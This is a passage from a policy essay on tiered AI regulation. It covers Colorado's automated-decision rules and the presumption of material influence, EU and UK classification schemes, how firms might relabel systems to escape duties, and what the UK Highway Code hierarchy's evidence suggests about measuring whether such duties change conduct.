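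Defining tiers by function can leave deployers uncertain about their duties. A florist with a chatbot can't tell from the words "reasonable care" how much testing it has to do. A legislature can help by naming a few steps that always count towards reasonable care, such as keeping a list of the AI systems in use and letting a named person switch them off. But those steps shouldn't be a complete defence, or they would become another tier with light duties.

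Colorado has no such minimum because its 2026 Act dropped the earlier duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains. If a firm's software doesn't "materially influence" important decisions, the firm has almost no duties under the Act for using it, though discrimination law still applies. Much therefore depends on those two words, which business and consumer groups argued about for months.

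### Tests of what a system does

Under Colorado's Act, a system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a "de minimis" (negligible) factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or limiting the options. The vendor's name for the product is irrelevant, so a ranked list of job applicants is still a ranking even if the vendor calls it "match insights".

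The Act's exclusions are easier to exploit. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, they cover tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The law firm Seyfarth also lists scheduling and customer-service triage as excluded functions.

But a summary can determine a decision without ranking anybody. Suppose a lender's software condenses forty pages of bank statements into five lines and always puts missed payments first. An officer who reads only those lines will probably refuse more people. Colorado's draft rules define an inference to include any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", so software that calls an applicant "financially stretched" is arguably making an inference as well as summarising. It is less clear how the rules would treat a summary that is accurate in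 every line but leaves out the applicant's steady salary.

The exclusion for consumer chatbots depends partly on labels, because a vendor can meet much of it by not advertising the chatbot for consequential decisions and by forbidding that use in its terms. But the exclusion also requires that nobody configure the chatbot for such decisions, and an investigator can check the settings.

Colorado's August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, was better on companion chatbots. It would have officials consider whether a chatbot has a name, an avatar or a backstory, remembers past conversations and offers continual validation. An investigator could check most of these features in an afternoon by talking to the chatbot. The draft also clarified an exemption for chatbots that stick to a narrow topic,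 such as scheduling an appointment. Simple menu-driven chatbots qualify only if they can't produce sexually explicit material or hold a conversation about suicide.

Tests of function need people to run them, and they give firms less certainty than a list of product types does. As in New York, employers with the same software can fall into different tiers, so the vendor can't tell customers in advance which duties they will have.

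### Presumptions that the deployer must rebut

A rejected applicant can't find out how much attention a manager paid to a score. Colorado's solution is to presume, from facts that are easier to establish, that the score influenced the decision, and let the deployer prove otherwise. In August, the Colorado Department of Law offered two standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public which to adopt.

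The presumption arose on the same facts under both standards. The system must have ranked, scored, classified or made a recommendation or prediction about the person, or set a threshold or narrowed the options. The decision-maker must have seen that output, or the system must have used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. The decision must also have been consistent with the output. The standards differed on what counted as negligible and how a deployer could rebut the presumption.

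| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the output is a negligible factor | Its effect was trivial or incidental. It does not become negligible just because other factors mattered more | It was not a substantial factor. This may be so if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that can rebut the presumption | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade | A decision-maker with authority and expertise independently reviewed substantial other information, and the outcome fits that information |

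Suppose a manager interviews two candidates, finds them almost equal and picks the one with the higher AI score. Under Standard 1 the score counts, because its effect was not trivial. Under Standard 2 the employer can argue that the interviews mattered far more, since they put both candidates ahead of everyone else. But the score still decided which of the two got the job, which is what matters to the candidate who lost.

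Standard 2 also accepts weaker evidence. A qualified manager with full authority can read every page of an application and still defer to the score, so this evidence shows only that she could have decided independently. A note she wrote before the score appeared is much better evidence, and it is fairly quick to write. At two minutes each, notes on 200 applicants would take less than seven hours.

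The phrase "significantly larger role" is also risky because, as in the example of Ana and Ben, a manager's marks can have most of the official weight but hardly affect the ranking. Officials applying Standard 2 would need to measure each factor's effect on the results and ignore its official weight.

SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, supported a strengthened Standard 2. It also wanted Colorado to accept that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. Suppose a lender's software approves 80% of applicants immediately and sends the rest to an officer, who refuses half of them. The officer makes every refusal, but the software determines which applicants risk one. Under SIFMA's approach, the applicants who most need an explanation of the software's role might not get one.

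CCIA (2026), a technology trade body, complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's, which applies when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Both states' rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and a firm operating in both may find that only Colorado's cover its tool. A higher threshold is simpler for firms but gives them more reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing, unless the law also defines what a real reviewer does.

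### Whether agreement proves influence

The Colorado Department of Law chose Standard 2 for its interim draft of 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed this on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The draft also let deployers rebut the presumption with consistently applied cut-offs or other evidence from the time of the decision. It still required the output to be "consistent with the outcome", and Crenshaw objected that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who agrees with the tool for independent reasons triggers the presumption, and this happens more often with more accurate tools.

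Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little. Suppose loan officers who never see a tool's recommendation agree with it on 85 files out of 100, while officers who do see it agree on 97. Most of the agreement in the second group would have happened without the tool. The evidence of influence is the 12-file increase, which nobody can detect from a single decision.

This argument works better against treating agreement as proof than against using it in a presumption. The presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the lender, unlike an applicant, can compare its officers in this way. The consequences of a mistake are also modest. A lender that the Act wrongly covers has to send notices, explain refusals and offer reviews, but the presumption doesn't make it liable for discrimination.

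EPIC, by contrast, criticised the draft as too lenient. Its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the October hearing that many of the rules would allow deployers to "continue to avoid responsibility". Standard 2 lends her complaint some support. An employer could appoint a qualified reviewer, supply a thick file and quietly expect the reviewer to follow the score. It would then have most of the evidence it needed, even though nobody had exercised independent judgement.

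*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an article for recruiters, reports that Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Under the adopted text, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". Staney does not list agreement with the tool as a condition, and lists disagreement with it as evidence in the employer's favour. If agreement is no longer a condition, Colorado has removed the feature that Crenshaw attacked but widened the presumption to every score a recruiter sees.

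Employers can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. The time requirement is useful because it is easy to check and hard to fake. A doctor who rejects an insurance claim in 1.2 seconds, as ProPublica reported of Cigna, would fail on that ground alone.

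In one example in the adopted rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without considering anything else cannot rebut it. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the August version would already have covered most software that ranks CVs.

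If employers can cite disagreement with the software as proof that their managers decide independently, they can fake that disagreement. An employer could tell staff to overrule the software in three of every hundred cases, choosing candidates whose scores are so close that the decision hardly matters. An investigator should therefore check whether managers ever overrule the software when the scores are far apart.

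The adopted rules also count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A lender therefore can't avoid the rules by arguing that its software only decides which existing borrowers to pursue. But Staney reports that in early December the rules were not yet final, and that a court order in xAI's challenge blocked enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Nobody yet knows how often deployers will succeed in rebutting the presumption.

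### Classification by an authority

In Britain the Secretary of State, rather than the carmaker, decides which cars count as self-driving, by listing them under a 2018 Act. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with an authorisation system that tests function: a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a car that needs a watchful driver fails the test even if it steers itself well.

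The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to promote an unauthorised vehicle to its likely users with certain terms that ministers specify. A second offence covers marketing that could confuse those users about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself without monitoring. Names like those Tesla used in California are an obvious target. The marketing offences have no enforcement record yet, because ministers must bring most of the Act into force in stages, which the government planned to complete in the second half of 2027.

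An AI regulator couldn't simply copy this system, because it depends on carmakers applying for the official label, which lets them sell a car whose driver can stop watching the road. An AI vendor usually wants to stay out of the higher tier, so it wouldn't apply. To get the same effect, the law would have to require vendors to get permission for the lighter tier.

That could take many officials. If 50 of them each examined two systems a week, they would get through about 5,000 a year, and 40,000 claims for exemption would take eight years. Vendors would update much of the software before anyone examined it. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed a faster method for the AI Act, in which a provider claiming an exemption would notify a national authority, which would have three months to object. The final Act replaced this with self-assessment and registration.

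A workable compromise is to require advance permission only for a few very dangerous uses, and let the authority reclassify anything else when it finds a mistake. Firms then don't have to wait for approval of other uses, but they can't assume their own classification is final. The European Commission has a power of this kind over general-purpose models.

### Published records of claimed exemptions

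It is much cheaper to let firms classify their own systems and require them to publish the classifications. The EU's register of exempted systems does part of this, although the Omnibus removed the summary of why each exemption applies. A useful entry would describe what the system does to people, estimate how many it affects, give the reason for the exemption and link to the vendor's sales page. Journalists could then check whether, for example, a system registered as performing a "narrow procedural task" is advertised as "finding your next star employee".

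The record has to include firms that say they have nothing to declare. In New York, researchers couldn't tell what most employers' silence meant because the law required nothing from those outside its scope. Suppose the city required each of the 267 employers in the study that were advertising jobs there to file an audit, claim that its tool was exempt, or state that it used no such tool. If 14 filed audits, 60 claimed exemptions and 180 said they had no tool, the city could easily identify the 13 that hadn't responded. It could also compare the 60 claims with what the vendors told their customers.

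Honest firms would have to spend an hour or two on each entry, and might reveal something useful to competitors. A dishonest firm can still lie, but a signed false statement is easier to punish than silence. Somebody has to check a random sample, or firms will learn that nobody reads the entries.

Colorado has no public register of this kind, but its August draft required deployers to keep private records of each human review that a rejected person requests. The records would show the reviewer's training, the evidence available, the times of the review and the reasons for the result. An investigator could use them to check, for example, whether one employee had completed 300 reviews in a morning.

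### Counting related firms and services together

The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates the largest technology companies. One of its tests is whether a service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to avoid the thresholds, whether by contract, by technical means or in any other way. If a company does this, the European Commission can still designate it as a company the Act covers.

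The words "in order to" make a ban on evasion harder to enforce, because a company can usually find a commercial reason for reorganising. An AI law could avoid arguments about motive by automatically combining services that have the same owner and do similar things. This would also push some companies that weren't trying to evade the rules into a higher tier, such as a group that buys a rival. A one-year grace period would deal with most of those cases.

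A regulator that adds up a company's services must also decide how to count people who use more than one. Suppose a company has two chatbot apps with 40 million users each, and the threshold is 45 million. If 25 million people use both apps, the total is 55 million people, which is above the threshold. If 38 million use both, the total is 42 million, which is below it. The company may have to match accounts across the apps to measure the overlap, which is bad for privacy. The regulator could instead accept an estimate from a survey, and count every account separately if the company doesn't produce one.

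Common ownership doesn't help when independent firms share the work. The Colorado Department of Law asked in its notice who should be responsible if a staffing agency runs a screening tool and an employer relies on the results. If each can say the other is responsible, the applicant gets no explanation from either. The simplest answer is to assign the deployer's duties to the employer, which makes the decision and can use its contract to require the agency's help.

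Colorado's August draft defined a "midstream developer" as a firm that builds a covered system into its own product and supplies that product to others. Such a firm would have to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. This keeps information from being lost between firms, but only if the original developer had to write the documents. The developer of a general language model often doesn't have to, because the Act's exclusions may apply to it.

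### Smaller steps between tiers

Colorado's August draft made one duty rise gradually with the harm. The Act requires human review of an adverse decision only if the review is commercially reasonable. To decide whether it is, officials would weigh the size and reversibility of the harm, the deployer's size and capacity, the cost of the review and several other factors. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, officials would presume that review was reasonable, and the deployer would have to prove otherwise.

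In one of the draft's examples, a property company whose software recommends not renewing a poor tenant's lease would have to consider the tenant's new evidence. In another, a shop that refuses somebody a store card might only have to check that the software had worked properly. Neither firm could change its duties much by renaming its software, because the duties depend on what the customer lost.

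Gradual duties are harder to predict than tiers, and some precautions, such as an outside audit, can't be divided. One solution is to choose firms for audit at random, with larger firms more likely to be chosen. Suppose an audit costs £200,000 and a lender's chance of having one rises in proportion to its applicants, reaching 100% at 200,000 a year. A lender with 50,000 applicants then has a 25% chance of an audit and an expected cost of £50,000. Each applicant adds £1 to the expected cost, so hiding a thousand of them saves only £1,000.

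Under this method, a small firm still faces a large bill in the year it is chosen for an audit, so the regulator might have to pay for those audits and recover the money through a small yearly fee. The fee could be £1 per applicant for every firm below the limit.

Dividing firms into more classes doesn't help unless their duties also change gradually. Colorado's August draft sorted chatbot operators into five bands by monthly users, from fewer than 500,000 to more than 10 million, but used the bands only in annual reports. Although the bands might help officials decide which reports to read first, they don't make the law less demanding for a small operator.

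### Review when use or capability changes

A correct classification can become wrong when a system or its use changes, even if its label stays the same. The developer may replace the underlying model, or a manager may start using the system's meeting summaries to decide whom to promote. The law should therefore require a new classification when a deployer gives a system a new purpose, lets it take new kinds of action or exposes a new group of people to it. A change of model should at least require new tests.

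If only changes trigger a review, firms have a reason to avoid changing old systems, as they do under the EU's exception for high-risk systems already on the market. A drafter can avoid this by also requiring a review of every system on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, so that refusing to repair a system doesn't postpone its review. Firms should make urgent safety repairs immediately and complete the paperwork afterwards.

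Full reviews of every change would overburden a firm that changes its software daily. It could instead keep 500 past cases and run each new version on them. If the new version changes the result in more than ten cases, or changes any result the firm has marked as critical, someone has to look at it before release. The firm would need to replace the cases regularly, or it might tune its software to pass the test.

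Colorado's August draft helped a little by requiring deployers to offer the tool's version number in any notice to a rejected person. A lawyer with several clients could then find out whether they had all dealt with the same version. The draft also had officials consider whether safeguards on children's chatbots still worked after model updates.

### An invented example with four deployers

The following firms, grades and thresholds are invented. Suppose a law grades each system as light, middle or strict on each of four measures, and the system's strictest grade sets its tier.

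- For capability, a system is strict if it can spend money or make contracts without a person's approval, and middle if it scores people or holds open-ended conversations.
- For reach, it is strict above 10 million people a year and middle above 100,000.
- For use, it is strict if it influences decisions about credit, jobs, housing or health care, and middle if it gives advice or companionship or runs part of a business.
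- For people exposed, the grade depends on how many are unusually vulnerable to the harm that the system can do.

| Deployer | Capability | Reach | Use | People exposed | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental surgery with a booking assistant | Light | Light | Light | Light | Light |
| Lender scoring 200,000 applicants a year | Middle | Middle | Strict | Middle | Strict |
| Companion app with 12 million users | Middle | Strict | Middle | Strict | Strict |
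| Small firm selling agents built on a leading model | Strict | Light | Middle | Light | Strict |

The dental surgery has some frightened patients and some children, but an assistant that only offers appointment times can do them little harm. The small firm's agents buy supplies and pay invoices for a few hundred businesses. An average of the four grades would have moved the small firm out of the strict tier because it has so few customers. Using the highest grade instead avoids this, but it puts very different firms in one tier, so their extra duties should depend on what put them there. The small firm needs spending limits and logs, while the companion app needs a plan for users in crisis.

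Each firm now tries to get or keep a lighter tier. The dental surgery installs an update that asks patients about pain and swelling and gives the earliest appointments to those it considers urgent. The surgery still calls the system a booking assistant, but the new questions trigger a review, which moves it to the strict tier because it now influences health care. The surgery can return to the light tier by switching the questions off.

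The lender renames its score an "advisory indicator" and has four loan officers sign every decision. If each works 1,600 hours a year and does nothing else, they have less than two minutes for each applicant. The law presumes that the score influenced the decisions, and the lender stays in the strict tier because it can't show that its officers had time to decide for themselves.

The companion app's owner splits it into three apps, for friendship, dating practice and help with sleep. Each belongs to a separate company and has 4 million users. The rule on related services counts their users together, so their reach is still 12 million. Even without that rule, the grade for people exposed would keep all three apps in the strict tier, because many of their users are lonely or in distress.

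The small firm removes the payment function from its agents and describes them, accurately, as assistants that prepare orders for approval. This lowers their capability level to middle, which moves the firm to the middle tier. An unrelated company then sells a £5 plug-in that lets the agents pay without asking, and most of the firm's customers install it. The firm stays in the middle tier under the test of function because its own product can't spend money. The rule on related firms doesn't apply either, because the two companies have different owners and no agreement with each other.

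When the customers install the plug-in, they become deployers of a strict-tier system and should review its classification, but many have five or six staff and won't realise this. The small firm that sells the agents still owes the minimum duty of care, so an injured person could argue that it knew how customers were using them and should have warned those customers or blocked the plug-in. A drafter could go further and classify a product as having any capability that its seller knows most customers have added. Sellers would then have a reason not to find out what customers add, and honest sellers would be responsible for software written by strangers.

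## Checking whether the duty changes conduct

A duty that firms can't escape by relabelling may still fail to make them more careful. The Highway Code's hierarchy has been in force for nearly five years, long enough to check whether it has changed how people drive. If it hasn't, an AI law that copied it might not change firms' conduct either. Most of the evidence concerns Rule H2, which advises drivers to give way to pedestrians at side roads, because observers can see whether drivers do.

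### What drivers do at side roads

The most direct evidence comes from London. *Driver compliance with the 2022 UK highway code rule on giving way* (O'Toole, Christie and Poulter, 2025) reports 809 observed encounters between drivers turning from a main road into a side road and pedestrians approaching the junction or waiting to cross. Only 31% of drivers gave way. Giving way was more common among women and taxi drivers, in the early afternoon, and when pedestrians were in a group rather than alone.

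The 31% figure has no baseline from before 2022, so the nearest substitute is a set of earlier British studies. *Design development of side road crossings for pedestrians and cyclists* (Flower, Ricci and Parkin, 2023) reviews these studies, in which drivers gave way in 26% to 59% of encounters at ordinary junctions. The 31% is near the bottom of that range, so there is no sign of a large improvement. But the studies used different junctions and may have counted different things. If drivers at the London junctions gave way only 20% of the time in 2021, the rule could have helped a good deal.

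Drivers did somewhat better in Scotland. A contractor filmed four sites in Glasgow and Edinburgh for Cycling Scotland's *Scottish road users' awareness of Highway Code rules* (2024). Drivers gave way to cyclists in 85% of relevant encounters but to pedestrians in only 43.2%. The pedestrian figure includes people who were already crossing, whom the Code protected long before 2022, so the figure for those waiting at the kerb is probably lower.

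The result also depends on what the observer counts. Flower and colleagues recorded whether the person crossing went first, chose to let the vehicle go, or had to stop because the driver didn't. At three ordinary junctions, 43% of people went first and drivers forced 11% to stop. At nine junctions without a zebra crossing where markings gave priority to a cycle track, 61% went first and drivers forced 26% to stop. The marked junctions were therefore better on the first measure and worse on the second, perhaps because people step out more readily when they think they have priority. The comparison is rough because about two thirds of the encounters at ordinary junctions came from one site in York with an ambiguous layout.

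### What drivers say

The motoring company RAC surveyed 2,500 drivers for *Two years on, half of drivers still unsure if Highway Code changes* (January 2024). Of these, 23% said they always gave way to pedestrians at junctions, and another 48% said they did so most of the time. When the same people described their experience as pedestrians, only 2% said other drivers always stopped for them, and 65% said drivers rarely or never did.

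The gap between 23% and 2% overstates the disagreement, because a pedestrian meets many drivers and can say that they stop "all the time" only if nearly all of them do. It is fairer to compare pedestrians' answers with the overall rate that drivers' answers imply. If "most of the time" means at least half, that rate is at least 47% of encounters. This is hard to reconcile with two thirds of pedestrians saying that drivers rarely or never give way, so some drivers are probably overstating how often they do.

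Many drivers also don't know the rules. Cycling Scotland surveyed 519 regular drivers in autumn 2023. Three quarters said they knew the Code well or fairly well, but only 52% were aware of the 2022 changes and 54% could identify the hierarchy correctly. Almost one in five thought that some motor vehicles were more vulnerable than people walking or cycling. In *More than two years on, yet two fifths of drivers still unaware* (2024), the AA, another motoring organisation, reported that 42% of drivers surveyed across Britain were unaware of the principle in H1, made up of 30% who didn't know whether such a rule existed and 12% who thought it didn't.

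These surveys are about the closest evidence there is on H1. The studies of giving way test only H2. H1 names no particular action, so a camera can't record whether somebody has obeyed it. To test H1, researchers would have to find out whether lorry drivers have become more careful since 2022, and whether their care has increased more than car drivers' has.

### Teaching the rule and marking the road

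Better teaching might help. In *Highway Code Intervention Evaluation Report*, Box (2025) tested a two-minute comic film in which an ice cream van driver explains the changes. She randomly assigned 254 drivers aged 25 or over to watch the comic film, a government campaign film or an unrelated road safety film. Of these, 210 answered the questions again four to six weeks later. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

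| Question and film | Before | Straight after | 4–6 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has priority at a side road: new film | 67 | 99 | 87 |
| Government film | 62 | 82 | 72 |
| Unrelated film | 65 | 67 | 65 |
| Space to leave a cyclist: new film | 37 | 73 | 51 |
| Government film | 36 | 35 | 47 |
| Unrelated film | 27 | 28 | 39 |

The new film clearly taught people the rule on side roads, but its lasting effect on the second question was much weaker. Correct answers rose by 14 percentage points in the group that saw it, but also by 11 and 12 points in the other two groups, perhaps because the survey had made people curious enough to look up the answer. Without those two groups for comparison, the whole rise would have been attributed to the film.

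Box measured knowledge, attitudes and intentions, but not how people drove. Drivers who saw the new film also said they were more likely to follow the Code, but most of that gain had disappeared by the follow-up. Co-Pilot, which made and sells the film, paid for the evaluation, though two outside professors reviewed the evaluation.

A University of Greenwich study published in July 2026, *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions*, tested changes to the road itself. Poulter, O'Toole and Christie showed 584 drivers photographs of junctions for 1.5 seconds each and, after each one, asked how likely they were to give way, from 1 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). About half the drivers saw some junctions with zebra stripes but no beacons. The stripes raised the average rating from 4.44 to 5.60. The other drivers saw a plainer crossing with two solid lines, which raised the average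 from 4.32 to 4.79, and a warning sign, which raised it from 4.18 to 4.93.

Only 45% of the drivers picked the correct version of H2 from four options. Those who did rated themselves 0.69 points more likely to give way, after the researchers allowed for age, crashes and attitudes to traffic law. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to know the rule, so considerate drivers may be more likely to learn it. The drivers were also stating their intentions about still pictures, and may give way less often in traffic.

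A trial in Cardiff used sensors to record encounters between drivers and pedestrians at three side roads for two weeks before and two weeks after workers painted similar stripes in late 2022. The Welsh Government's *Side Road Zebra Crossings Trials in Wales* (2023) reports that drivers went first in 60% fewer encounters at two sites and 39% fewer at the third. The trial had no unpainted junctions for comparison, and some of the effect may have been novelty because the second fortnight came so soon after the painting. Still, because the trial has a baseline, it is stronger evidence of a change in conduct than anything available for H2 alone.

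### Why casualty figures can't isolate the rule

The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* records 409 pedestrian deaths in 2024, compared with 470 in 2019 and 361 in 2021. Deaths in 2024 were 13% lower than in the last year before the pandemic and 13% higher than in the last year before the rule. Both comparisons are weak evidence about H2's effect, because people travelled much less during the pandemic and the later rise may only reflect their return to the roads.

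The new rules also took effect throughout Britain on the same day, so no group of British drivers remained under the old ones. Other things changed as well, including the default speed limit in built-up parts of Wales, which fell to 20 mph in September 2023. Most pedestrian deaths also have nothing to do with H2, since the Department for Transport reports that 57% do not happen at or within 20 metres of a junction. If H2 prevented a tenth of the remaining deaths, it would save about 18 lives a year. That would be worthwhile, but the annual total is about 400, and chance alone can easily move it by 20 in either direction.

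Injury figures don't settle the matter either. According to road.cc, cyclist deaths fell for the fifth year in a row in 2025, to 79, while the number of cyclists seriously injured rose by 14%. Either side of the debate over the hierarchy could cite one of these figures, but neither figure accounts for how far people cycled. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that, among all road users, deaths fell by 3% in 2025 while the total killed or seriously injured rose by 4%.

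Many drivers don't know about the hierarchy, and most of those observed in London didn't follow its clearest rule. We don't know whether they would have behaved even worse without it, because nobody set up the necessary measurements in 2021.

### What an AI regulator would have to measure

An AI regulator could avoid that mistake by collecting baseline data before a duty starts. Colorado has little time left to do this, since its law on automated decisions is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A legislature could also create a comparison group by starting the duty six months earlier for a randomly chosen half of the firms.

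Suppose a legislature phases in the duty for clinics that use AI to sort patients' messages. In the clinics that start early, the share of urgent messages that a nurse reads within an hour rises from 70% to 85%. In the clinics still waiting, it rises from 70% to 80%, because the software has improved. The duty then probably accounts for about 5 of the 15 points. Some patients would get the law's protection later than others, which is a drawback, but legislatures often phase in duties anyway.

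The regulator also has to observe conduct, because a clinic may not follow its policy on human review, just as drivers who say they give way may not do so. An inspector could send the clinic 20 invented messages that describe chest pain vaguely and count how many reach a nurse within an hour. For employers, an inspector could submit matched applications or use the system's logs to see how long managers spent on each file. The tests should be unannounced, and the clinic's should be few, because each one takes up a nurse's time. These tests would reveal more than New York's published audits, which show how a hiring tool scores people but not how managers use the scores.

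Complaints are a poor substitute for these observations. When people in Colorado start learning from notices that software helped to reject them, more of them will probably complain, even if the decisions are getting better. Similarly, at the marked junctions, more people went first and more had to stop.

Finally, the regulator needs to know how much harm occurs per use. Suppose a chatbot causes 30 serious harms in 10 million conversations one year and 45 in 30 million the next. The number of harms has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 3 per million to 1.5. A regulator who saw only the number of harms would think the service had become more dangerous.

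A single small deployer has too few cases to show whether the duty reduces harm. If one message in 100,000 leads to serious harm, a clinic that handles 20,000 a year can expect one such harm every five years, so a year without one doesn't tell the regulator whether the clinic was careful. But 500 such clinics would handle 10 million messages a year and expect 100 harms. A fall to 70 across the group would be large enough to take seriously. The regulator can therefore use harm rates to judge the duty, but has to judge each clinic by its conduct.

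### What incident reports can supply

Incident reports could provide a count of harms, but current reporting duties cover few of the harms that deployers cause. The critical safety incidents that frontier developers must report to California are rare, extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. If a clinic using an AI model overlooks an urgent message, the law requires neither the clinic nor the model's developer to report it.

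California's incident reports have not yet produced official statistics. The law exempts them from public records requests and requires the state's emergency services office to publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027. New York's reporting duty also starts that month. The EU's AI Act does not require the European Commission to publish a count of the serious incidents that developers in the systemic-risk tier report. None of these duties requires developers to report how often people used the model, so even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate.

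The AI Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems come closer to what a regulator needs. They cover deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and deployers must report serious incidents they identify to the provider and the authorities. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring until December 2027. The reports on age checks and crisis referrals in Colorado's draft chatbot rules would be more useful in one respect, because they would show how well a safeguard works and a regulator could compare them from year to year.

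Any system of this kind will miss some harms. Police have collected road injury reports for decades, yet Cycling Scotland says the official figures are thought to understate cyclists' injuries by at least half. Many job applicants whom software wrongly rejects, unlike injured cyclists, do not know that they have been harmed.

A regulator can estimate how many serious errors go unreported by checking a random sample of decisions. Suppose experts re-examine 1,000 of a lender's decisions and find 12 serious errors, of which the lender had reported three. The lender is then reporting about a quarter of its serious errors, so if it reported 300 in a year, it probably made about 1,200. If it reported 600 the next year, the regulator should take another sample before concluding that the lender had become less careful, because the lender might only have become better at finding its mistakes.
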